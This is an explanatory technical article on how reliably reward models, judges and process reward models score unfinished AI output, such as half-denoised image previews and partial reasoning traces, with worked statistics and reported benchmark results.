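# How reliable are automated graders on unfinished AI output?

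## What is a grader of unfinished output, and how is its reliability measured?

An automated grader is a program that scores the output of a generative model, such as an image, an essay or a solution to a mathematics problem. Graders usually score complete outputs, but developers sometimes want a score before the generator has finished. For example, a text-to-image model given the prompt "a photo of four bananas" turns random noise into a picture over 40 steps. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a judge to estimate the probability that the picture contained exactly four bananas after step 8, when it was still a blur. That estimate helped determine whether the model would run the remaining 32 steps or abandon the picture.

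### Why grade early?

One reason to grade unfinished output is to save computation. The simplest way to use a grader during generation is best-of-N, which means generating N outputs, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. This works with any generator, but *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is wasteful because every candidate has to run to the end before the grader can reject it. Eight images at 40 steps each take 320 evaluations of the network. If the grader instead discards half the candidates at step 8 and half of the rest at step 16, the schedule Fan and colleagues used, the total is 8 × 8 + 4 × 8 + 2 × 24 = 144 evaluations. The saving is worthwhile only if the early scores are accurate enough to keep the best candidates.

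Graders can also steer an output while a model is generating it. In reward-guided decoding for language models, the grader's score influences how the text continues. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists this among the methods that do not change the generator's weights. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree search in which the model writes several possible next steps and the grader picks which branches to extend.

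Grading unfinished output may also help with training. If a model writes a twenty-step solution and is scored only at the end, the score contains very little information about which step was wrong. Scoring each step might provide that information.

### Prefixes and previews

A language model ordinarily writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and does not go back to change earlier tokens. The part written so far, called the prefix, therefore stays fixed as the beginning of the final output. Some models write a trace, a long chain of reasoning steps, before they answer, and a grader can score the prefix at the end of any step.

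Image generators of the diffusion and flow type work differently. They start from pure noise and remove it gradually from the whole picture at once. During training, a flow model sees mixtures of a clean image x₀ and random noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t is the noise level, 1 for pure noise and 0 for a clean image. In this setup, which *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states compactly, the network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, the direction from the clean image to the noise. Subtract t times the velocity from the mixture and the noise cancels:

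xₜ − t v = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε − t ε + t x₀ = x₀

At any step, the model's estimate of the clean image, called the preview, is the current state minus the product of the noise level t and the predicted velocity. For example, if a pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, and t is 0.75, its current state is −0.1 and its velocity is −1.2. The formula then gives −0.1 − 0.75 × (−1.2) = 0.8, which is the clean value.

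That arithmetic is exact only when the velocity is exact, and during generation the model can only estimate the velocity because there is no clean image yet. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) expresses the preview as the expected clean image given the current noisy one. This is in effect an average of all the images that could still emerge, and averaging many sharp images produces a blurry one. The paper also notes that early steps settle composition and layout, while late steps fill in texture. A preview may therefore show the number of bananas well before it shows the texture of their skins.

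Previews are cheap. The sampler computes the velocity at every step anyway, so the only extra work is decoding the estimate into pixels. (Some papers, Yu and colleagues among them, write the formula with a plus sign because their velocity points the other way.)

### Reward models, judges and process reward models

A reward model returns a number, and it usually learns to do so from comparisons. Annotators look at two finished outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe how AI systems now often take the annotators' place, mainly because human labels are expensive. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

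loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where r is the model's score and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes them apart in the right direction. Only the difference enters the formula. One could add 100 to every score without changing the loss, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing until there is another reward to set beside it.

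For text, training applies this loss to the score at the last token of each response. Standard training discards whatever the network outputs at earlier positions, as Nikulkov (2026) stresses in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Image reward models, including ImageReward, one of the most common, have similarly learned from human preferences between finished images.

A judge is a general language or vision-language model prompted to grade. It needs no special training, and its user can change the question at will. It can write a critique, give a mark or choose between two candidates. The user can also ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" as a score.

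Process reward models (PRMs), also called per-step verifiers, grade reasoning one step at a time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that produces a score at a special marker after each step, using only the problem and the steps up to that point. Its training labels come from human experts or from automatic methods such as sampling continuations. An outcome reward, by contrast, goes only to the finished output. It can come from a reward model or from a simple program that compares the final answer with the known one.

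### What a score on a partial output can mean

A grader that gives a half-finished solution a score of 0.7 might be estimating whether the part already written is correct, or how well the output is likely to end. Liu and colleagues call these "correctness" and "value", and the two can easily differ. A model can set up an Olympiad problem without a mistake and still have little chance of finishing it. Or it can make a mistake in step 3, correct it in step 5 and reach the right answer.

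A solution that reaches the right answer can still contain wrong steps. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of error-finding in mathematics, experts checked model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the distinction between a correct answer and correct steps does not depend on them.

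Unfinished images have the same ambiguity. If the prompt asks for four bananas, a preview with three clear bananas and a yellow smudge doesn't yet match it, but the image is on course if the smudge is becoming a fourth banana.

For reasoning, the second meaning can be defined precisely as the success probability of a prefix, which is the chance that a given model, continuing from that prefix, reaches a correct final answer. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so it has to be estimated. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to sample N continuations, called rollouts, and divide the number that end correctly, K, by N. With 12 successes out of 16, the estimate is 0.75 and the standard error is about 0.11, so a single estimate of this kind is fairly rough.

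A prefix's probability of success depends on which model continues it, because a strong model may rescue a prefix that a weak one cannot. Suppose a PRM gives a prefix 0.80, the strong model that supplied its training rollouts succeeds from there 75% of the time, and the weaker model now in use succeeds 40% of the time. The PRM's score is 0.40 too high for the weaker model. Of that error, 0.05 comes from failing to learn the training target and 0.35 from the change of model. For preference-trained reward models, the corresponding quantity is the expected final reward given the text so far. Nikulkov states explicitly that this measures the expected outcome after continuation, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix.

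### Measures of reliability

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a grader scores the better output higher. Suppose a prompt produces five half-finished images, three of which go on to satisfy it and two of which do not. That makes six pairs of a success and a failure. A grader that scores the success higher in five of the six has a pair accuracy of 83%; flipping a coin would give 50%. The finished images determine which one in each pair is better, but the grader sees only the half-finished versions. For text, Nikulkov takes a better and a worse response, cuts both in half and checks whether the better one already scores higher.

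Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings. It is the number of pairs that both rankings order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. If the finished images rank A, B, C, D and the early scores rank them B, A, C, D, the rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. Yu and colleagues compare early reward scores with the reward scores of the finished images. This tests whether a grader's early scores predict its final ones, so a grader that judges images badly could still get a tau of 1.

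Most of the ranking is irrelevant for pruning, as long as the candidate that would end up best is kept. Yu and colleagues call the probability of keeping it pruning recall. If there are 20 candidates and the image that ends up best ranks seventh at the early check, a rule that keeps the top half will keep it, but a rule that keeps the top 30% will discard it. Yu and colleagues average over rules that keep between 10% and 90% of the candidates. Random pruning would average 0.5, so a recall of 0.7 is less impressive than it may sound.

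*ProcessBench* measures whether per-step verifiers can find the error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions, and the task is to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. One problem is to find an n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The model-written solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then wrongly equates cos 208° with cos(180° − 208°). A later step, cos(−28°) = cos 28°, is true but builds on that error. Zheng and colleagues avoid having to decide whether such a step is correct by counting only the first error.

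The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of erroneous solutions in which the grader locates the first error exactly, and the share of correct solutions that it passes. A grader that achieves 60% on the former and 90% on the latter gets 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72. A grader that never flags an error gets 0% and 100%, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%. PRMs return scores, so they also need a threshold. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) states that a step counts as flagged when its score falls below the threshold, and that the first flagged step must be the annotated one, so flagging one step too early is scored the same as missing the error.

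The labels also have a selection effect. Although the experts had reference solutions, Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions being labeled, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed. The remaining cases are probably clearer than the average mistake.

Calibration is how closely a grader's scores, read as probabilities, match actual success rates. If a PRM gives 0.8 to each of 100 prefixes and 60 of them end correctly, the gap between score and success rate is 0.2. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by score and averages this gap across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). It is 0.28 in this example and would be 0.24 if the PRM had given each prefix 0.6. *Distributional Process Reward Models*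 (2026) reports both measures for PRMs.

In practice, most of the errors are overestimates. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that PRMs without special correction consistently overestimate the probability of success, especially when a weaker model does the continuing. Qiao and colleagues (2026) found the same bias when a small model completed the prefixes, and it was larger on an unfamiliar set of problems.

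How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N needs only the right order among candidates for the same prompt, so a grader whose scores all run 0.2 too high does no harm there, but it would make a rule that stops whenever the score passes 0.7 stop too early. A grader that gives every prefix the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on such tests may not predict how well a reward model performs in best-of-N, search or training.

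### Reinforcement learning and the credit for each step

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces outputs, receives rewards and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received higher rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of outputs. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the advantages are about +1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training then makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy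 learns nothing from that prompt. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that when the only reward comes at the end, every token in an output must get the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to filler, because the reward still to come and the group mean that GRPO subtracts are both the same at every position.

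*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applied the method to image generators, giving every denoising step the same advantage, based on the finished picture. Savani and colleagues object that this can reinforce an early mistake, such as a wrong colour, because later steps repaired it. Developers can assign credit more precisely by branching from intermediate points and finishing every branch, which takes a lot of computation, or by grading the intermediate points themselves. *DeepSeekMath* had already included a way to grade intermediate points in text, in which a PRM scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps.

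## Why would a grader do worse before the output is finished?

A grader may score unfinished output inaccurately for three main reasons. The outcome may still be open, in which case even a perfect grader could not predict it reliably. The grader may have been trained only on finished output. The question may also be ambiguous, so that the grader estimates one thing while the people testing it measure another. Waiting for more output helps with the first problem and retraining helps with the second, but neither resolves an ambiguous question.

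### The ceiling set by an open outcome

Let R be the final score of an output, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let m be the expected value of R given the part that exists so far. With scores of 1 and 0, m is the success probability. The variance of R has two parts:

Var(R) = Var(m) + the average variance of R among completions of the same partial output

A grader that sees only the partial output has to give all its completions the same score, so it has no way to track the second part. To turn this into a limit on accuracy, let g be the grader's score. Averaging over the completions of each partial output leaves g as it was and turns R into m, so Cov(g, R) = Cov(g, m). A covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

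corr(g, R)² = Cov(g, m)² / (Var(g) Var(R)) ≤ Var(m) / Var(R)

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) contains a general proof. The proof also shows that only m itself, possibly shifted or multiplied by a positive number, reaches the maximum correlation. The result is much older than AI graders. Statisticians call the square root of the right-hand side the correlation ratio, and *On Conditional Correlations* (2018) credits it to Pearson.

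Suppose that half of all attempts at a task succeed, and that early prefixes come in two equally common kinds, with success chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Then Var(R) is 0.25 and Var(m) is 0.1², or 0.01. The squared correlation can be at most 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, so the correlation can be at most 0.2.

For pair accuracy, pick one attempt that will succeed and one that will fail. The success has the more promising kind of prefix with probability 0.6, and the failure has the less promising kind with probability 0.6. A perfect grader therefore gets 36% of such pairs right and 16% wrong. In the other 48% both prefixes are of the same kind and it has to give a tie. If ties count half, its pair accuracy is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, which most people would take for a poor grader. Later in the same attempts, the two chances have moved apart to 0.9 and 0.1:

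| | Early prefixes | Later prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Success chances | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Var(m) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Var(m) / Var(R) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Best possible correlation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Best possible pair accuracy | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The ceiling never falls as more of the output appears. The current m is always the average of the values it might take next. This makes it a martingale, a property Nikulkov tries to build into the successive scores of a reward model. In the example, a prefix with a success chance of 0.6 moves up to 0.9 with probability 0.625 and down to 0.1 with probability 0.375, which averages to 0.6. These moves have a variance of 0.15, and adding it to the earlier 0.01 gives the later 0.16. Since a variance cannot be negative, Var(m) cannot fall.

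This is true on average over many outputs, but the success probability of a single trace can drop. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) estimated success rates from successive prefixes of a small reasoning model's traces. On traces that ended correctly, the rate had to end near 1, and it usually got there through several gains and some setbacks. Most of the model's self-corrections changed the rate only slightly, but a few raised it a lot and some lowered it.

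Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, explains where the gains come from. When a language model reasons without outside tools, the only randomness is in its choice of tokens, so the remaining variance in the outcome is the sum of what each choice contributes. A choice contributes the variance of the success probability across the possible next tokens. Most of the total may come from one choice between a sound method and a hopeless one, which Li calls a critical fork, whereas choosing between two paraphrases adds nothing. If a single choice moves the success probability of the prefix above from 0.6 to either 0.9 or 0.1, it removes 0.15 of a remaining variance of 0.24. A developer who can choose when to grade should therefore grade just after a fork, because waiting through the filler that follows gains very little.

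*SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to choosing which model should fix a software bug. A cheap model works on the bug for three turns, and then a predictor trained on such records is used to choose whether to let it continue or hand the bug to an expensive model. The paper proves that the best possible decision based on the partial record is, on average, at least as good as the best possible decision based on the bug description alone. It scores a router 0 if it does no better than mixing the two models at random, and 1 if it matches the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, the three turns raised the score by 15.3 percentage points to 0.780. The proof covers only ideal decisions, so a real grader can still get worse with more text if it handles long inputs badly.

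The ceiling also depends on which outputs the test pools. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success chance of 0.9, and half are hard, with a chance of 0.1. A grader that reads only the problem statement then gets a correlation of 0.8 and a pair accuracy of 0.90, but it is useless for choosing between two attempts at the same problem, which best-of-N requires. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) deals with this by comparing, within each problem, continuations of a model's own prefix with a fresh start that has the same total number of tokens.

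### Deterministic image samplers

Many image generators draw random noise once and then follow a fixed rule, so the starting noise determines the final image, as *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) notes. The current state then fixes R exactly, so m equals R and the ceiling is 1 even when the picture is pure noise. A grader with access to the state could in principle run the sampler to the end and score the result, though that would defeat the purpose of grading early. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from how the grader reads the state.

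Other samplers add fresh noise at each step, so the same half-denoised state can lead to different images, and the ceiling starts below 1 and rises, as it does for text. Yu and colleagues point out that the two types of sampler can have the same distribution of states at every noise level. Two large collections of half-denoised pictures could therefore be statistically indistinguishable, yet one could have a ceiling of 1 and the other a much lower ceiling, only because their samplers continue differently. Text generation is also deterministic if a language model always picks its most probable next token, and every prefix then has a success probability of 0 or 1. Even with added noise, an image's outcome may be settled early, since Fan and colleagues found that the first few steps largely decide whether a picture will match its prompt.

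An early preview averages many possible final images, so it doesn't identify the one the sampler will produce, even when that image is already fixed. Two states with similar previews may end as different pictures, and a grader that scores only the previews can miss the difference. One remedy is to predict the final image more accurately before the reward model scores it. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) does this with a flow map, a network that jumps along the sampler's path in a single step.

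### Training on finished output only

The Bradley-Terry loss in ordinary reward-model training compares the scores of two complete responses. Two reward models that give the same scores to every complete response therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on every half-response, and training does not favour either. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained this way may give partial text any score. In practice, its scores on partial text depend on how the network generalises, which could be well or badly.

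A grader can do worse on unfinished output because of distribution shift, which means that its inputs in use differ from those it was trained on. The shift harms a ranking when it affects some candidates more than others. For example, Yu and colleagues found that image reward models give higher scores to cartoonish previews, whose simple shapes and strong edges look finished early, than to previews of pictures that will end up more detailed.

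The obvious remedy is to train on unfinished output, with the final score as the target. If the training loss is the squared difference between the early score g and the final score R, its average splits into two parts:

average of (R − g)² = average variance of R among completions + average of (g − m)²

Nikulkov proves that the minimum is at g = m, the score that also reaches the ceiling. Training can shrink only the second term, so for the early prefixes in the example, the first term stays at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 regardless of the amount of data.

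The same formula shows how distribution shift can increase a grader's squared error without making its ranking worse. Suppose a grader learned from later prefixes to give 0.9 to promising ones and 0.1 to unpromising ones, and does the same for early prefixes. It still ranks the early prefixes as well as possible, with a pair accuracy of 0.60. But its squared error is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every prefix 0.5.

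### An ambiguous question

Nikulkov gives the example of solving for x when x + y = 3 and x is greater than y by 1. One solution correctly reaches 2y = 2 but then wrongly concludes that y = 2. If the model then checks its work, finds that x would be 3 and the sum 5, and corrects y to 1, it still gets the right answer. A model that usually checks its work may have had a 90% chance of success even just after the mistake. Another solution starts by squaring the first equation to get x² + 2xy + y² = 9. This is true but doesn't help, and a weak model might keep doing algebra until it runs out of tokens.

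*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature defines process reward models in two ways, by correctness and by the chance of success. The definition determines whether the mistaken step or the useless one should score higher. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Because later steps may build on the error, it labels whole prefixes, and a prefix that contains an error stays wrong however the trace continues, whereas a success probability can recover completely.

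Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that a step's correctness should depend on the reasoning itself, not on which model continues it. They therefore count a mistaken step as a false positive if the continuation repairs it, and a sound step as a false negative if the continuation fails. When they labelled a step correct if at least one sampled continuation reached the right answer, the labels agreed with human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. Neither more samples nor a stronger model brought the labels close to human judgement. More samples would have reduced ordinary sampling error, so the disagreement does not appear to be that kind of error.

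Whether these cases count as errors depends on the grader's purpose, though. Someone choosing which of eight attempts to continue should care about the chance of success, so a repaired mistake is no reason to abandon an attempt, while someone checking a proof should care about the steps. A grader built for one purpose can score poorly when tested on the other. A grader that found every error in *ProcessBench* would reject about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer, and a test against final answers would count each of those rejections as a grading error.

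### Telling the causes apart

Comparing different graders on the same partial output can help separate the causes. If another grader does much better, the information was there and the original grader failed to use it. Nikulkov's largest standard reward model ranked 60.1% of pairs correctly from the first half of each response. The same base model, trained so that its intermediate scores predict its final one, ranked 88.9% correctly from the same halves. Uncertainty about how the responses would end cannot explain that difference, because both graders scored the same text. If every available grader does badly, however, the outcome may still be undecided or the graders may share a weakness, and this test cannot show which.

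The other way is to keep the same grader and sample many completions of the same partial output. If their final scores differ widely, the outcome was not yet settled. If the final scores are nearly all the same and the early score was still wrong, the problem is the grader or the question. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts reasoning traces partway, regenerates the rest, and finds that the original answer comes back more often when it was correct, so traces that end in a wrong answer tend to be less settled at the cut.

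Completions can also be used to estimate the ceiling, but a naive calculation overestimates it. With 16 completions per prefix, sampling noise adds 0.24/16 = 0.015 to the true variance of 0.01 in the early example. This raises the estimated ceiling from a correlation of 0.2 to 0.32. Li subtracts a similar bias when looking for forks. Sampling completions also takes a lot of compute. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) calculates that N completions from every token of a T-token trace require about NT²/2 new tokens, which is 8 million for 16 completions and a trace of only 1,000 tokens. Sampling only at the ends of 20 equal steps would take about 150,000.

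The completions of a prefix can't show what the grader was supposed to estimate. If a prefix gets a low score but nearly all its completions succeed, someone still has to check the prefix for a mistake. If it contains one, the grader may have been right about the steps.

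## How much accuracy do image reward models lose on half-denoised images?

The clearest measurement comes from Yu and colleagues, who used Flux.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, to generate 20 images for each of 100 prompts in 35 denoising steps. None of the prompts were in their training data. They scored the previews at steps 7, 14 and 21 with standard image reward models and compared each ranking with the ranking of the finished images. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.258 at step 7, 0.521 at step 14 and 0.693 at step 21.

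If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2. Twenty images make 190 pairs. About 161 of them were in their final order at step 21, and about 120 were at step 7. Random guessing would get 95.

The chance of keeping the image that ends up best fell more slowly, from 0.944 at step 21 to 0.863 at step 14 and 0.712 at step 7. Random pruning would keep it with a chance of 0.5. The 0.712 figure implies that, on average, that image ranked about sixth or seventh out of 20 at step 7.

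Flux used its usual deterministic sampler here, so the starting noise had already determined every finished image by step 7. This loss therefore comes from the blur in the previews and the way reward models handle it, not from randomness later in the sampling.

### Why cartoons score well early

Reward models lose accuracy partly because they are biased towards cartoonish previews. Models trained on finished images score fine detail highly, and the preview of an intricate painting still lacks that detail, while the preview of a flat cartoon already has most of the detail of the finished image.

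Suppose a painting would finish with a score of 1.5 and a cartoon with 1.2. If the blur at step 7 lowers the painting's score by 0.6 and the cartoon's by 0.1, the cartoon leads by 0.2 and a pruning rule may discard the better image. If the blur lowered both scores by 0.6, the painting would still lead. Generating more candidates doesn't fix this, because the error consistently favors cartoons and a larger pool also contains more overrated cartoons.

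### Retraining the reward model on previews

Yu and colleagues' repair is called noise-aware reward fine-tuning and forms part of a search method named DOG-Trim. It needs a list of prompts but no new human labels:

1. Generate four images in parallel for each of 5,000 prompts, and save the previews at the steps where pruning will take place.
2. Score the finished images with the original reward model.
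3. Train a copy of the reward model to predict the finished image's score from its preview, by minimising the squared error.
4. Start with previews from late steps, which are nearly clean, and move gradually to noisier ones, saving a separate copy of the weights at each step.

The result is a separate grader for each of steps 21, 14 and 7. The original reward model still handles steps 28 and 35.

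Flux tends to draw very similar pictures for the same prompt, which leaves few differences in score to learn from. Yu and colleagues address this with a technique called Repel, which pushes apart the internal features of the parallel images during the first few denoising steps.

| | Step 7 | Step 14 | Step 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, original | 0.258 | 0.521 | 0.693 |
| Kendall's tau, retrained | 0.410 | 0.645 | 0.736 |
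| Pairs in final order, original | 62.9% | 76.1% | 84.7% |
| Pairs in final order, retrained | 70.5% | 82.3% | 86.8% |
| Recall of the eventual best, original | 0.712 | 0.863 | 0.944 |
| Recall of the eventual best, retrained | 0.812 | 0.922 | 0.962 |

Most of the improvement came from training on previews, which raised tau at step 7 to 0.396 without either refinement. Repel helped most at step 21. The gradual schedule made little difference to the rankings. When Yu and colleagues added it to Repel, tau at step 7 fell from 0.417 to 0.410, although recall rose from 0.792 to 0.812.

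Retraining the grader closes about a fifth of the gap to perfect agreement at step 7, a quarter at step 14 and a seventh at step 21. At steps 7 and 14, retraining improves accuracy less than waiting seven more steps and using the original grader, but waiting takes extra computation for every candidate, while retraining is done only once.

It is unclear how much of the remaining loss could be recovered from previews, because images that will end up different can have similar previews. A better grader might also help, and *Keystone*, by Fan and colleagues, uses a general vision-language model to judge previews.

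The problem also appears with two other image generators. With the original reward models, tau at step 7 was 0.253 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.274 for SDXL. Retraining the reward models on Flux previews raised these to 0.351 and 0.361, although the training data included no images from either generator. These gains are roughly two thirds of the gain on Flux.

Better early rankings don't always lead to much better pictures. When Yu and colleagues pruned with ImageReward, retraining it raised the average final score from 1.582 to 1.820, compared with 1.163 for a random image. With HPSv2.1, another reward model trained on human preferences, retraining raised the score only from 0.3338 to 0.3349, compared with 0.3114 for a random image. Pruning with HPSv2.1 had already produced nearly all of the improvement before the model was retrained.

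### Reading the noisy state directly

Most current image generators work on latents, which are compressed representations of images, and use a separate decoder to turn the finished latent into pixels. Grading a preview therefore means estimating the clean latent, decoding it and scoring the picture. A grader can instead score the noisy latent directly. A diffusion model is a natural starting point for such a grader because it is already trained on latents at every noise level.

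Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, built a grader of this kind from the denoising network and text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and another from SDXL. Each grader's network processes the noisy latent together with the prompt. The grader averages the network's internal features over the whole picture, projects them into the same space as the encoded prompt and uses the similarity between the two as the score. They trained the graders on pairs of finished images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices, adding the same amount of noise to both images and applying the Bradley-Terry loss.

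This training assumes that the better finished image is still the better one after noise is added. Zhang, Da and colleagues argue that this is often false. If the winner has finer detail but matches the prompt less well, the noise hides the detail but leaves the poorer match visible. In Pick-a-Pic, over 70% of winners scored worse than the loser on automated measures of aesthetics, prompt match or both. The team therefore kept only pairs whose winner matched the prompt at least as well as the loser and was at most slightly less attractive, which left about 169,000 of the 512,000 pairs with a winner. A stricter filter, which also required the winner to be at least as attractive, produced a grader whose scores closely tracked aesthetics and largely failed to reflect the prompt.

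Whether such pairs really have the wrong label depends on what the grader should estimate. If the aim is to predict which image will be better when finished, the human label is still right, and the noise only makes it harder to predict. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, build this idea into the loss of a newer latent grader, DiNa-LRM. They keep the label at every noise level t but make the predicted preference less certain as t rises:

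P(winner preferred) = Φ( (r(winner) − r(loser)) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)) )

Here r is the grader's score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0.2 gives a probability of 92% on clean images, 58% at t = 0.5 and 55% at t = 0.75. According to Liu, Yang and colleagues, this drop stops uninformative, very noisy pairs from destabilising training. They mainly use the grader to score finished images, after adding a little noise to them.

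The evidence that Zhang, Da and colleagues' grader is accurate at high noise is mostly indirect. An earlier preview-based grader was so inaccurate at high noise that its developers trained their generator only on samples up to timestep 750 of 1,000. Zhang, Da and colleagues went up to 950 and found that samples from 750 to 950 alone improved a generator almost as much as samples from the whole range. The grader's scores must therefore contain useful information at those noise levels, but we can't tell from this how many pairs it gets right.

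Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *DRM*. Their diffusion-based reward model starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its last three layers removed, which leaves about 2 billion parameters. The remaining layers turn a noisy latent into features, and a small convolutional network arranges these as a spatial map and reduces them to one score. They trained the model on 1.4 million image pairs labeled with human preferences. For each pair, they drew a random timestep, added the corresponding amount of noise to both images and applied the Bradley-Terry loss.

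On the test set of HPDv3, a collection of human preferences between images, DRM agreed with people on 74.0% of pairs when the images were clean. Agreement was 73.0% at timestep 500 of 1,000, where the latent is half image and half noise, and 65.1% at timestep 750, where it is three-quarters noise. DRM therefore kept 96% of its advantage over guessing at timestep 500 and 63% at timestep 750.

The older reward models PickScore and HPSv2 reached 65.6% and 65.3% on the same test with clean images, so DRM was about as accurate on a latent that was three-quarters noise as they were on the finished image. Starting from an image generator's weights seems to help a lot. At 256 by 256 pixels, the same architecture reached 71.9% on clean images after one pass through the data when it started from those weights, but only 63.0% after three passes when it started from random ones. The best reward model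 in the comparison, the 7-billion-parameter HPSv3, was still more accurate than DRM on clean images, at 76.9%.

DRM's figures look much better than those for previews, but its test is easier in at least one way. For previews, Yu and colleagues ranked 20 images that one generator had made for one prompt, and such images tend to be alike. The DRM test is harder in another way, because people labelled the finished images and the developers added noise afterwards. Many different pictures could have produced the same very noisy latent, but the label belongs to only one of them. Even a perfect grader would therefore lose some accuracy at timestep 750, whereas a perfect grader of Flux's deterministic states would not.

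### NoisyCLIP

Early grading can also help when the only concern is whether a picture matches its prompt. CLIP, a widely used model from 2021, converts images and texts into vectors and scores the match by how similar the two vectors are. In *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP's image encoder on 50,000 noisy latents from steps 20 to 29 of 50-step SDXL runs, after converting the latents to rough colour images with a simple linear formula. The training moved each latent's vector towards that of its own prompt and away from those of the other prompts in the batch, so the resulting model, NoisyCLIP, never learned from the scores of finished images.

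In a test of NoisyCLIP, the retrained version of CLIP, each grader chose one image per prompt partway through generation. VQAScore then measured how well the finished version matched the prompt, using the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. At steps 21 to 30, the original CLIP's selections averaged 0.657 and NoisyCLIP's averaged 0.709. When the original CLIP chose among finished images, its selections averaged 0.747. Retraining thus recovered a little over half the loss, and retraining SigLIP, a similar model, recovered almost the same proportion.

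Ramos and colleagues also state that early selection halves the computation and keeps 98% of the performance of CLIP on finished images. Starting six images, choosing one at step 20 and finishing only that one takes 6 × 20 + 30 = 150 steps instead of 300. The 98% is less impressive, because a random image does nearly as well. On prompts about spatial relations, with ten candidates each, the average candidate scored 0.798 and CLIP's choice among the finished images scored 0.837, so a random choice already keeps 95%. NoisyCLIP's choice midway scored 0.817, which is about half of CLIP's gain over the average candidate. The original CLIP's choice at that stage scored 0.805, less than a fifth of that gain. On prompts with a negation, such as "a shelf without books", NoisyCLIP's choices scored 0.517, slightly below the average candidate's 0.523.

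The noise level in training also matters. A version trained on steps 10 to 19 judged early latents best but did worse near the end of generation, while training on steps 40 to 49 had the opposite effect. Ramos and colleagues chose steps 20 to 29 as a compromise. Yu and colleagues avoid the compromise by saving separate weights for each step, but this requires keeping several graders.

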